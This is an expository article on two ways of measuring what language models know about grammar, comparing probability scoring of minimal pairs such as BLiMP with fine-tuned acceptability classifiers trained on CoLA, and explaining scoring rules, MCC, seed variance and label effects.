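# Minimal pairs and supervised classification as measures of what a language model knows about grammar

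## What the two methods measure

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text, and uses those to assign probabilities to whole sentences. It learns these probabilities from large amounts of ordinary text, in a stage called pretraining. No one labels the sentences in this text as grammatical or ungrammatical. Yet current models write fluent English, so they must learn a good deal of grammar from it. Linguists and computer scientists have spent about a decade trying to find out how much they learn and what kind.

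Minimal pairs and supervised classification measure different things, though the score from either is easy to read as "how much grammar the model knows". The minimal-pair method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and one not. Supervised classification trains the model further (fine-tuning) on sentences labeled "acceptable" or "unacceptable", then scores how well it classifies new sentences.

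### Acceptability and grammaticality

A sentence is grammatical if it obeys the rules of a particular formal grammar, and acceptable if native speakers intuitively judge it to be a possible sentence of their language. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) makes the same distinction. The two properties mostly coincide, and linguists want them to. Noam Chomsky wrote in 1957 that a good grammar should generate every string that speakers accept and no others.

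Whether a sentence is grammatical can differ from whether it sounds acceptable to people. Paul McCartney's line about the world "in which we live in" breaks the rules of English by repeating the preposition, but many listeners hear nothing wrong with it. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which Chomsky used to argue that probability is no guide to grammaticality, follows the rules but strikes many people as odd.

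Nobody can observe grammaticality directly, so the test sets consist of acceptability judgements from linguists, teachers or paid volunteers. Papers in this field often use the word "grammatical" anyway.

### The probability of a sentence

Most current language models read from left to right. As Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the usual arrangement, the model receives a sequence of words and predicts the one that follows. A standard result in probability theory, the chain rule, turns these predictions into a probability for the whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write it like this for a sentence of n words:

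P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × P(w₃ given w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ given w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. In practice the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words. Multiplying many small probabilities can give a result too small for a computer to store, so programs add their logarithms instead. A log probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence.

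*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its set of 67,000 English minimal pairs with "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The probabilities below for this pair are invented. Each word counts as one token, and so does the end of the sentence.

| Next token | "disgust": probability | "disgust": log | "disgusts": probability | "disgusts": log |
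|---|---|---|---|---|
| These | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| casseroles | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| disgust / disgusts | 0.0008 | −7.13 | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| Kayla | 0.0005 | −7.60 | 0.0006 | −7.42 |
| end of sentence | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| Whole sentence | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | −29.75 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −31.65 |

The acceptable sentence has a total 1.90 higher than the other, which makes it about 6.7 times as probable. "These" and "casseroles" contribute the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the difference.

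The totals alone are little evidence of acceptability. Both sentences are very improbable, as nearly all sentences are, and much of the improbability comes from the rare word "casseroles". If "dogs" replaced it with a probability of 0.005 and nothing else changed, the unacceptable "These dogs disgusts Kayla" would score −27.74, higher than the acceptable sentence about casseroles. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues therefore treat probability as a proxy for acceptability only when length and vocabulary are controlled.

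Even in a well-matched pair, words after the crucial one can change which sentence scores higher. If the model gave "Kayla" a probability of 0.005 after "disgusts", the unacceptable sentence would score higher, at −29.53, although the model still gave "disgust" eight times the probability of "disgusts" at the point where the grammar matters. Later words can also help the acceptable sentence. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous". If "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous", the acceptable sentence can score higher even if the model did not favour "are" after "the cats".

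### Scoring pairs

The minimal-pair method puts this calculation to work as follows:

1. Researchers write or collect pairs in which one sentence is acceptable, the other is not, and little else differs.
2. They run both sentences through the pretrained model and record the log probability of every token. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay as pretraining left them.
3. They combine the token values into one score per sentence, usually by adding them up.
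4. They count the pair as correct if the acceptable sentence has the higher score, and report the percentage of correct pairs. Guessing earns 50%.

Testing a model on a task for which it has had no training and no examples goes by the name of zero-shot evaluation.

The result depends on the pretrained model, the choice of pairs and the scoring rule. For a pair such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", researchers can add up the log probabilities of all the words in each sentence, or they can compare only the probabilities of "disgust" and "disgusts" after "These casseroles". The second rule stops the probability of "Kayla" from affecting the result.

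Masked language models such as BERT need a different scoring rule. They are pretrained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, so they provide no left-to-right probabilities to multiply. Jentoft and Samuel (2023), in *NoCoLA*, a study of Norwegian, score such models by hiding each token in turn, recording the log probability of the hidden token given all the others, and averaging over the sentence. The result, called a pseudo-log-likelihood, is usable as a score but is not the probability of the sentence. Averaging the log probabilities can also rank the two sentences of a pair differently than adding them would when one sentence splits into more tokens than the other, as might happen if "disgusts" became "disgust" plus "s".

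Anyone who runs the same model on the same pairs with the same rule should get the same percentage.

### Training a classifier

The second method takes more steps, and more decisions:

1. Researchers gather sentences with a label each and divide them into a training set, a development set and a test set.
2. They add a new output layer to the pretrained model. In the recipe that Jentoft and Samuel follow, a special marker goes in front of every sentence, the model computes a list of numbers for that marker in the context of the whole sentence, and the new layer converts the list into a verdict.
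3. They train on the labelled sentences. The training program compares verdicts with labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, both in the new layer and in the pretrained model underneath.
4. They use the development set to choose settings, such as the size of each adjustment and the number of passes through the data.
5. They score the finished classifier on the test set, which it has not met before.

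In a milder variant, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman froze the part of their best system that reads the sentence and trained only a small classifier on top of it. The classifier is then a kind of probe, a small program used to test whether a model's internal representations carry some piece of information. Training on the labels cannot change the representations, but it still affects how the classifier uses them.

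A classifier score therefore depends on the pretrained model, the labelled data, the added layer, the training settings and the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, which set the initial weights of the added layer and the order of the training sentences. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports runs with every combination of a set of initial weights and a set of data orders, and the two sources contributed about equally to the spread in scores. On CoLA, the standard English collection of labelled sentences, some runs scored only about as well as a program that always gives the most common label, even though the model, data and settings were the same as in the other runs. This makes a single run weak evidence, so Jentoft and Samuel report the mean and standard deviation of five runs.

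The commonest label is a problem for the scoring as well. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a program that answers "acceptable" every time is right 70% of the time and knows nothing. Researchers therefore prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which runs from −1 for a classifier that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. It uses four counts: acceptable sentences that the classifier labels correctly (TP, for true positives) or incorrectly (FN, false negatives), and unacceptable sentences that it labels correctly (TN, true negatives) or incorrectly (FP, false positives). Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give the formula:

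MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here are three invented classifiers on 100 sentences, of which 70 are acceptable:

| Classifier | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 63 | 7 | 15 | 15 | 78% | 0.44 |
| Always "acceptable" | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Coin toss | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 0 |

For the fine-tuned model, the MCC is 840 divided by about 1,898, or about 0.44. The model's accuracy is 78%, but it misses half of the unacceptable sentences, which lowers its MCC. For the program that always gives one answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman replace the empty counts with a tiny number and let it shrink toward zero, which gives an MCC of 0.

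Minimal pairs need only plain accuracy, because each pair contains exactly one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The two methods' scores are therefore on different scales. Guessing earns 50% accuracy on minimal pairs but a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0 on classification. Some papers, including *NoCoLA*, multiply the MCC by 100, so a 60 on one measure may not be comparable to a 60 on the other.

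### Two differences at once

It is tempting to treat the gap between the methods as a gap between an untrained model and a trained one. There is a second difference, though. The minimal-pair method compares two sentences, while the classifier has to judge one sentence alone. Either could change without the other, which gives four possible designs:

| | No training on the task | Training on the task |
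|---|---|---|
| Compares two sentences | Minimal pairs | A fine-tuned classifier rates both sentences of a pair, and the higher rating wins |
| Judges one sentence | A sentence score plus a cut-off | The usual fine-tuned classifier |

Judging one sentence alone is probably harder than comparing two. Both sentences in a pair contain the rare word "casseroles", so its rarity cancels out. A classifier given only one sentence has to distinguish "casseroles", which is merely rare, from "disgusts", which is wrong, and it also needs a threshold for acceptability. Single sentences may also be harder for people to judge. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman's human judges disagreed with linguists' published labels more often than those in an earlier study, and a reviewer suggested that the earlier task, choosing between the two sentences of a pair, was easier.

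The design with a cut-off shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman tried a method from Lau and colleagues, which corrects the log probability of each word for how common the word is and uses the lowest result as the sentence's score. The language model gets no training on acceptability, but turning its scores into judgements requires a cut-off, which the researchers had to set with labelled data. They found the best value on nine tenths of the test sentences, applied it to the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had covered them all.

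Warstadt, Singh and Bowman defend testing models on single sentences by noting that linguists mostly publish yes-or-no judgements of individual sentences, and that the dominant theories make yes-or-no predictions. Ranking a pair doesn't require a yes-or-no judgement of either sentence. Their argument seems a fair reason to test models on classification, but it doesn't justify training them on it. When a fine-tuned classifier does well, its score alone cannot separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned from the labels.

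### What "innate" means when said of a model

Jentoft and Samuel write that one cannot tell whether a fine-tuned classifier's performance comes from the model's "innate" abilities or from the supervised training. They offer probability comparison as a better estimate of the model's innate grammatical understanding. By "innate" they mean whatever the model has learned from text in pretraining, before it sees a labelled example.

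Linguists use "innate" to mean nearly the opposite. In *Innateness and Language*, Dupre adopts a definition on which a linguistic ability is innate only if the learner's exposure to the environment cannot explain it and a learning system specific to language must. Chomsky's best-known argument for such a system is based on how English speakers form questions. They turn "The man who is tall is in the room" into "Is the man who is tall in the room?" and never into "Is the man who tall is in the room?", although moving the first "is" to the front looks like the simpler rule. Chomsky claimed that children may hear few or no sentences that would teach them the difference, and concluded that they are born with part of the knowledge they need. Researchers still dispute whether this is true of children, and neither minimal pairs nor supervised classification was designed to settle the question.

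A model's closest equivalent to an inborn endowment is its architecture and random initial weights before pretraining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* reports that models are commonly assumed to have no language-specific knowledge at this stage. It cautions, however, that engineers designed the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current models, with language in mind, and that it may have hidden biases towards the structures of human languages. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe such biases as a collection of soft constraints, some of them useful for many tasks besides language, rather than as a grammar with a few settings left to fix.

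A high score on minimal pairs can be indirect evidence about whether people have inborn grammatical rules. If a model with no inborn grammar learns a contrast from text alone, the contrast is learnable from text, which weakens the case for an inborn rule in people. How much it weakens the case depends on how much text the model needed. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, according to an estimate cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while recent large models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

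## Training a classifier on labelled sentences: CoLA

The best-known classification test of acceptability is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman released in 2018. It has 10,657 English sentences, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

### Where the sentences come from

Native speakers rarely write unacceptable sentences, so ordinary text is a poor source of them. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman took the sentences in CoLA from 23 linguistics publications. Linguists invent examples such as "Many evidence was provided" to make a point about one construction, so a bad example usually has only one thing wrong with it. They mark the bad examples with an asterisk, and these marks supplied the labels. The largest sources are an undergraduate syntax textbook (1,965 sentences), a reference book on English verbs (1,459) and John Ross's 1967 dissertation on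 islands (1,029). An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of, which is why "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" is unacceptable.

Warstadt, Singh and Bowman dropped some kinds of bad examples from CoLA: sentences that are odd only because of how the world works ("Bill fell off the ladder in an hour"), sentences that are fine but cannot carry a particular meaning, and made-up words such as "arrivable". They also dropped violations of schoolroom rules, like the one against ending a sentence with a preposition, because people learn those rules from teachers rather than by growing up with the language.

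Linguists sometimes print two versions of a sentence as one, as in "Betsy buttered (*at) the toast". CoLA includes both versions as full sentences, each with its own label. It therefore contains some minimal pairs, but a classifier judges the two sentences in a pair separately.

They divided the sentences like this:

| | From the 17 training sources | From 6 other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,551 | none |
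| Development | 527 | 516 |
| Test | 530 | 533 |

The second column tests for one kind of overfitting. A classifier might do well on new sentences from a textbook it trained on because it has adapted to the topics that textbook uses most often. It can't adapt in this way to a publication that wasn't in its training data.

### How far people agree with the labels

Five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers, judged 200 of the sentences. On average they agreed with the published label 86.1% of the time, with an MCC of 0.697. Their majority judgment differed from the label on 13% of the sentences. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman attributed one or two percentage points of that to errors in scanning the publications, and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. The students agreed more with one another than with the labels, each matching the group's majority on an average of 93%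 of sentences.

This means a model can exceed the human score without being better at English than the students. A classifier that judged exactly like a typical student would get about 0.70. To score much higher, it would have to match the labels where the students don't, which training on thousands of labels from the same linguists can help it do. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues note that fine-tuned models soon approached or exceeded individual human agreement with CoLA.

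Warstadt, Singh and Bowman chose single sentences partly because linguists mostly publish yes-or-no judgements. They also wanted to test many unrelated constructions with one classifier, on a task that native speakers can do without training in linguistics. They discussed minimal pairs as an alternative and left a comparison of the two methods to future work.

### Changing the labelled sentences

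Their best system starts with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. They trained the encoder to tell real sentences from fakes, which they made with a language model or by shuffling words. Then they froze it and trained a small classifier on CoLA to read its output. The table gives the MCC of the best run of several systems, all of which use the same kind of language model underneath:

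| System | Training sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a cut-off set on CoLA | 0.253 | 0.238 |
| Real/fake encoder, no training on CoLA | 0.265 | 0.177 |
| Encoder and classifier both trained on CoLA | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Real/fake encoder, classifier trained on CoLA | 0.341 | 0.281 |
| Average person | 0.644 | 0.738 |

The classifiers trained on CoLA did worse on sentences from unfamiliar publications. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman suspect that the classifiers had specialised in the constructions of the training set. That probably explains part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because the real/fake encoder that had no training on CoLA lost even more (0.088, against 0.060 for the best system). The sentences from unfamiliar publications also aren't simply harder, at least for people.

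To find out how much the labels contribute, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman drew random training sets of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 sentences and trained 20 classifiers on each, and 20 more on the full set. Each tenfold increase in the number of sentences raised scores by roughly the same amount. A set of 300 sentences, fewer than 100 of them unacceptable, was enough to teach the classifiers much of what they learned from the full set. The researchers infer that the labels mostly teach a classifier to use grammatical knowledge that the encoder already has.

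This is the best argument for reading a CoLA score as a measure of built-in knowledge, because a hundred ungrammatical sentences can illustrate only a small part of English grammar. Still, the scores kept rising beyond 300 labelled sentences, and the researchers expected that ten times as much labelled data might help significantly. Their encoder had also been trained on a similar task using shuffled sentences, which are mostly ungrammatical. A model trained only to predict words might need more than 300 labels.

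They also varied which publications went into the training set. Using the same encoder, they held out a different random group of publications five times and trained 20 classifiers each time. Across these five divisions and the original one, the average MCC on familiar sources ranged from 0.243 to 0.357. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar sources ranged from 0.162 to −0.024, so in one case the classifiers did slightly better on publications that were not in their training set. The test sentences changed along with the training sentences, so these results don't fully isolate the labels' effect on learning. Still, the lowest average on familiar sources was about a third below the highest, with no change to the encoder.

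Tests of single rules give a more specific picture. Here the language model with a cut-off competes with the best kind of classifier, which takes a language model's internal values as its input:

| Contrast | Language model with a cut-off | Real/fake encoder, classifier trained on CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| My friend has / *have to go | 0.599 | 0.302 |
| What did John fry / *fry the potato? | 0.601 | 0.000 |
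| The bubble popped / *blew | 0.270 | 0.449 |

On the first two contrasts, the language model's probabilities carry information that the classifier does not use. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman suspect that the labels caused the poor result on agreement. They estimate that only about 6% of CoLA's examples involve errors of word form, whereas over 40% of a sample they annotated involve unusual arrangements of a verb and its arguments, which the "popped / blew" contrast tests. If they are right, the classifier does well on what its training set covers. But the experiment cannot rule out that the encoder lost the information about agreement before the classifier could use it.

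### Scoring one construction at a time

Warstadt and Bowman (2019), in *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments*, went further into which constructions cause trouble. One of them annotated all 1,043 development sentences by hand for 13 classes of phenomena, such as questions, passives and reflexive pronouns. They then compared the 2018 system with two newer models, BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, training each 20 times from different random starting points. The MCCs on the whole CoLA test set were:

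| | Mean | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 system | 0.320 | 0.007 | 0.330 |
| GPT | 0.528 | 0.023 | 0.575 |
| BERT | 0.582 | 0.032 | 0.622 |
| People | 0.697 | 0.042 | 0.726 |

BERT's mean covers only 15 of its 20 runs. The other five scored exactly 0, and Warstadt and Bowman discarded them as degenerate. Including them would lower the mean to about 0.44, well below GPT's, so BERT ranks above GPT only if they are left out. Leaving them out is defensible. All 20 runs began with the same pretrained BERT and used the same labels, so a score of 0 can't mean that BERT learned no grammar in pretraining.

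The gap between the 2018 system and the other two is also hard to interpret. Warstadt and Bowman kept the older encoder frozen, as its designers had, but trained every layer of GPT and BERT on CoLA. The newer models had also been pretrained on far more text. Some of the improvement may come from better pretraining and some from adjusting every layer to fit the labels.

All three models did best on plain sentences such as "Bo ate an apple". They did nearly as well on passives and other unusual verb patterns, though later tests with minimal pairs gave weaker evidence that models have learned these patterns. All three had trouble with questions and relative clauses, perhaps because the question word can be far from the gap it belongs to. GPT and BERT outperformed the third model most on sentences that link distant words, such as "Bo tries to love himself", but did no better than it on sentences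 with optional modifiers, such as "Sue exercises in the morning".

Some constructions tend to occur together in CoLA because its sentences are whatever linguists happened to publish. For instance, embedded questions often occur with omitted words, largely because one source is an article about sentences like "I saw someone, but I don't know who". A model that does badly on embedded questions may therefore be failing because of the omission.

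### The same model with different seeds

BERT's five zeros were not a freak result. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, fine-tuned the large version of BERT on CoLA with 25 seeds, first with the usual recipe and then with one of their own:

| Recipe | Mean MCC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: 3 passes through the data | 0.456 | 0.256 | 0.646 |
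| Changed: 20 passes, smaller first steps | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.653 |

The best run's score barely changed, but the mean score rose by 0.165, about three times the difference between GPT and BERT in Warstadt and Bowman's table. The pretrained model and the labels stayed the same.

Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to vanishing gradients. A gradient determines how far each weight moves in a training step. In a failed run on a related task, the gradients in BERT's lower layers were close to zero, so most of the network hardly learned anything. A shortage of labelled data was not the cause. Many more runs failed with only 1,000 sentences from CoLA, but only one in 25 failed when training lasted as many steps as it would have with the full set.

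Luck can also raise a score. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* reports 625 runs of BERT on CoLA that differed only in their random seeds. The best run reached 0.676 on the development set, compared with 0.606 and 0.621 in earlier publications with the same model. That is close to the 0.680 published for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with improved pretraining. Anyone who reports only their best run can get a higher score by doing more runs, and a reader could easily mistake the gain for a better model.

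Two runs with similar scores can also make different mistakes. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks, including CoLA. On a task about word meanings, average accuracy was 68%, but two runs gave the same answer on only 79% of the items. If CoLA behaves similarly, the constructions that a fine-tuned model gets wrong may change from one run to the next. Averaging over many restarts, as Warstadt and Bowman do, is a sensible protection against this.

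### What a score can reflect

Pretraining, the labels and the training run can each raise or lower a classifier's score:

| | A high score may mean that | A low score may mean that |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | pretraining had already taught it the distinction | pretraining had not taught it the distinction |
| Labels | they taught the distinction, or the habits of these particular linguists | they included too few examples of the construction, or were wrong |
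| Training run | the seed was lucky, or the researchers picked the best of many | the run failed, or the recipe was poor |

BERT's score of 0.582 could reflect many combinations of what the encoder already represented, what the labels added, and chance variation between training runs. Repeating the training with many seeds shows how much the score varies between runs, but it doesn't separate the encoder's contribution from that of the labels, because fine-tuning uses the labels to change the encoder. Even with a frozen encoder, the small classifier on top may miss something that the encoder represents well.

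Warstadt and Bowman acknowledge that it is unclear how far a failure reflects "a weakness of the encoder rather than the training data or probing classifier". Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues gave the same problem as a reason to use minimal pairs.

The labels are less of a problem when comparing models. If two encoders are trained on the same labels, with the same procedure and many random seeds, the labels alone cannot explain why one scores higher. One encoder could still be easier to train or learn faster from the labels.

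### Supervised testing in 2025 and 2026

CoLA now has counterparts in many languages, but they don't all measure the same thing. *DaLA* (2025), which presents a Danish benchmark, reports that the Chinese corpus takes its labels from ordinary native speakers, not linguists. *QFrCoLA* (2025) contains nearly 28,000 sentences of Quebec French from two official language guides. Its labels follow official norms rather than speakers' judgments, so a model could lose points for accepting what people in Quebec actually say.

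In 2025 Xing, Huang and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Linguistic Acceptability Judgments of Large Language Models in Multilingual Contexts*, tested models on English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. They asked eight large models whether each sentence was acceptable, without giving any examples, and fine-tuned two smaller ones. They call the first approach zero-shot, but it relies on the model's answer to a question and not on the probability of the sentence. For comparison they used the scores of older fine-tuned models such as BERT. Some of the MCCs, with "new" marking sentences from sources outside the training set:

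| | English | English, new | Japanese | Japanese, new | Russian | Russian, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, fine-tuned | 0.725 | 0.565 | 0.466 | 0.506 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.708 | 0.638 | 0.426 | 0.478 | 0.463 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-V3, only asked | 0.711 | 0.654 | 0.400 | 0.675 | 0.412 | 0.603 |

The older models beat DeepSeek-V3 on familiar sources in all three languages and lost to it on new ones. Chinese had no older model for comparison, but there too DeepSeek-V3 (0.711) beat the fine-tuned Qwen (0.626). Training on labels seems to help most with sentences that resemble the training set, as it did in 2018. But CoLA has been public for years, so the pretraining data of large models may include its sentences, possibly with the labels. And the fine-tuned models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the large models that Xing and colleagues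 prompted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

After fine-tuning on English alone, the other small model, Suzume-Llama-3-8B, judged 81.2% of the Japanese sentences from familiar sources correctly. But about 83% of the Japanese corpus is acceptable, and the model had learned to do little more than label sentences acceptable, so its MCC was only 0.117.

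Some researchers now use CoLA classifiers to evaluate text rather than studying the classifiers themselves. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on CoLA to grade text that another language model produced at different stages of its training. For this purpose, it doesn't matter where the classifier's knowledge came from, as long as its classifications are correct. However, a classifier trained on linguists' short examples may not be reliable on running text.

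Recent work on what pretraining teaches has moved to frozen models and very simple probes. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) worry that a probe trained on a small set like CoLA could overfit, and argue that such sets are better kept for testing. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, much as Warstadt, Singh and Bowman had made some of their fake sentences. A linear probe trained to tell the originals from the damaged copies then separated CoLA's acceptable and unacceptable sentences better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. Random damage teaches a probe little about, for example, reflexive pronouns, so its success on CoLA is harder to attribute to the training labels.

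The probe's advantage was less consistent when it had to compare two sentences. On Dutch minimal pairs, sentence probability beat the English-trained probe in all four models tested, by 86% to 84% in the closest case. The probe did better when the same Dutch sentences were judged one at a time.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, simplify the training further. They average a model's internal values separately over some grammatical sentences (μ₁) and some ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and take the difference as a direction, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its centred representation x satisfies θ · x > 0. The method needs no learning rate, number of passes or random initial weights, so a run cannot fail in the way that BERT's did. The choice of labelled sentences still matters, so they repeat each test with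 100 random samples and compare the results with probes fitted to shuffled labels. Across 25 models, they found that the direction separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and also does so for many constructions the probe was not fitted on.

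## Comparing probabilities within sentence pairs: BLiMP

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences avoids the labels that complicate a CoLA score. The best-known collection of such pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which grew out of smaller tests of subject-verb agreement.

### Early tests of agreement

An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject even when another noun comes between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, because people can mistakenly make the verb agree with it and write "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time. They gave a language model the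 start of a Wikipedia sentence and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

They also trained networks of the same kind directly on agreement, with about 121,500 labelled examples:

| What the network learned to do | Errors |
|---|---|
| Choose between two forms of a given verb | 0.80% |
| Predict whether the next verb is singular or plural | 0.83% |
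| Judge whole sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Predict the next word, without labels | 6.78% |

Most of the sentences were easy. A network trained on the labels made fewer than 5% errors even though it saw only the nouns. Sentences with attractors were much harder. Even a Google language model that was among the best of its time chose the wrong verb in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor.

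Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement. Later language models have proved this too pessimistic, but the table still illustrates how far the two measurements can diverge.

Comparing two verb forms works only when the sentences are identical up to the verb. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, wanted to test pairs such as "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". "Ever" is a negative polarity item, roughly a word that needs a negative context. These sentences differ from the first word, so they have no shared opening after which to compare two words. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of whole sentences, using about 350,000 pairs that they generated from templates.

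On the simple pairs with "ever", people chose correctly 98% of the time and the LSTM 40%. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, chose correctly 6% of the time. Both models did worse than guessing, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". The LSTM seemed to give "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but the difference was too small to make up for the rarer opening. So the score reflected how common the first two words were as well as what the model had learned about "ever".

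### How BLiMP controls its pairs

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues wanted to cover much more of English grammar without the confusion caused by training on labels. Their sentence pairs therefore had to match in length and word choice, to avoid accidents like the one with "most students".

BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and each set tests one contrast. Linguists wrote a template for each set that fixes the order of phrases in both sentences of a pair. A program fills in the template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. The entries are labeled for grammar and meaning, for instance whether a noun is plural or a verb takes an object, so the program can combine them sensibly. The two sentences have the same number of entries, and at most one entry differs. In some sets they contain the same words in a different order.

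The control is not perfect. "Visit" and "drop by" each count as one entry, so one sentence can be a word longer than the other, though whether the good or bad sentence is longer is generally random. The program also produces some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are equally odd, so the effect should cancel out. A more difficult problem is that a word may be more common than its replacement, even when the sentences are the same length.

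### Checking the pairs with people

Twenty native speakers chose the more acceptable sentence in each of five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues kept a set only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, so they dropped two sets.

The human score is the lower figure, 88.6%. It includes individual crowd workers' mistakes, so a model can beat it without knowing English better than people do. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) describes 88.6% as the majority vote of 20 people, which makes exceeding it sound more impressive than it is.

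Some of BLiMP's labels are doubtful. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) re-examines the published human judgements, which cover 348 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, at most half of the judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". If the rest of BLiMP is similar, about one label in twenty lacks majority support, and a model that scores close to 100% is matching the templates' labels even in those pairs.

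AI models are bad at finding the doubtful pairs. When Tang and Qu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the better sentence, each model detected between 9% and 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single human judge detected 47%. The models caught more when they rated each sentence separately, but they also flagged many good pairs. Across BLiMP and a similar collection in Quebec French, ten small open language models scored 18.9 points lower on the good pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the other good pairs. Deleting the flagged pairs would therefore remove many of the items that people get right and language models get wrong.

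### The results in 2020

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues tested four models. The 5-gram model learned from 3.1 billion tokens, the LSTM from 83 million and Transformer-XL, an early Transformer, from 103 million. OpenAI's GPT-2, in a version with 774 million parameters, had read roughly 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct pairs:

| Category | Sets | Example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
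|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / *herself | 47.9 | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / *boasting Mark | 71.9 | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / *himself | 64.4 | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / *unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5 | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
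| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / *chairs | 70.0 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | 2 | …one important book and Stacey cleans a few / *…one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what / *that many waiters find | 60.2 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / *broken the unicycle | 79.5 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
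| Islands | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / *Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly / *ever tipped over | 45.5 | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / *at most six guys | 53.5 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
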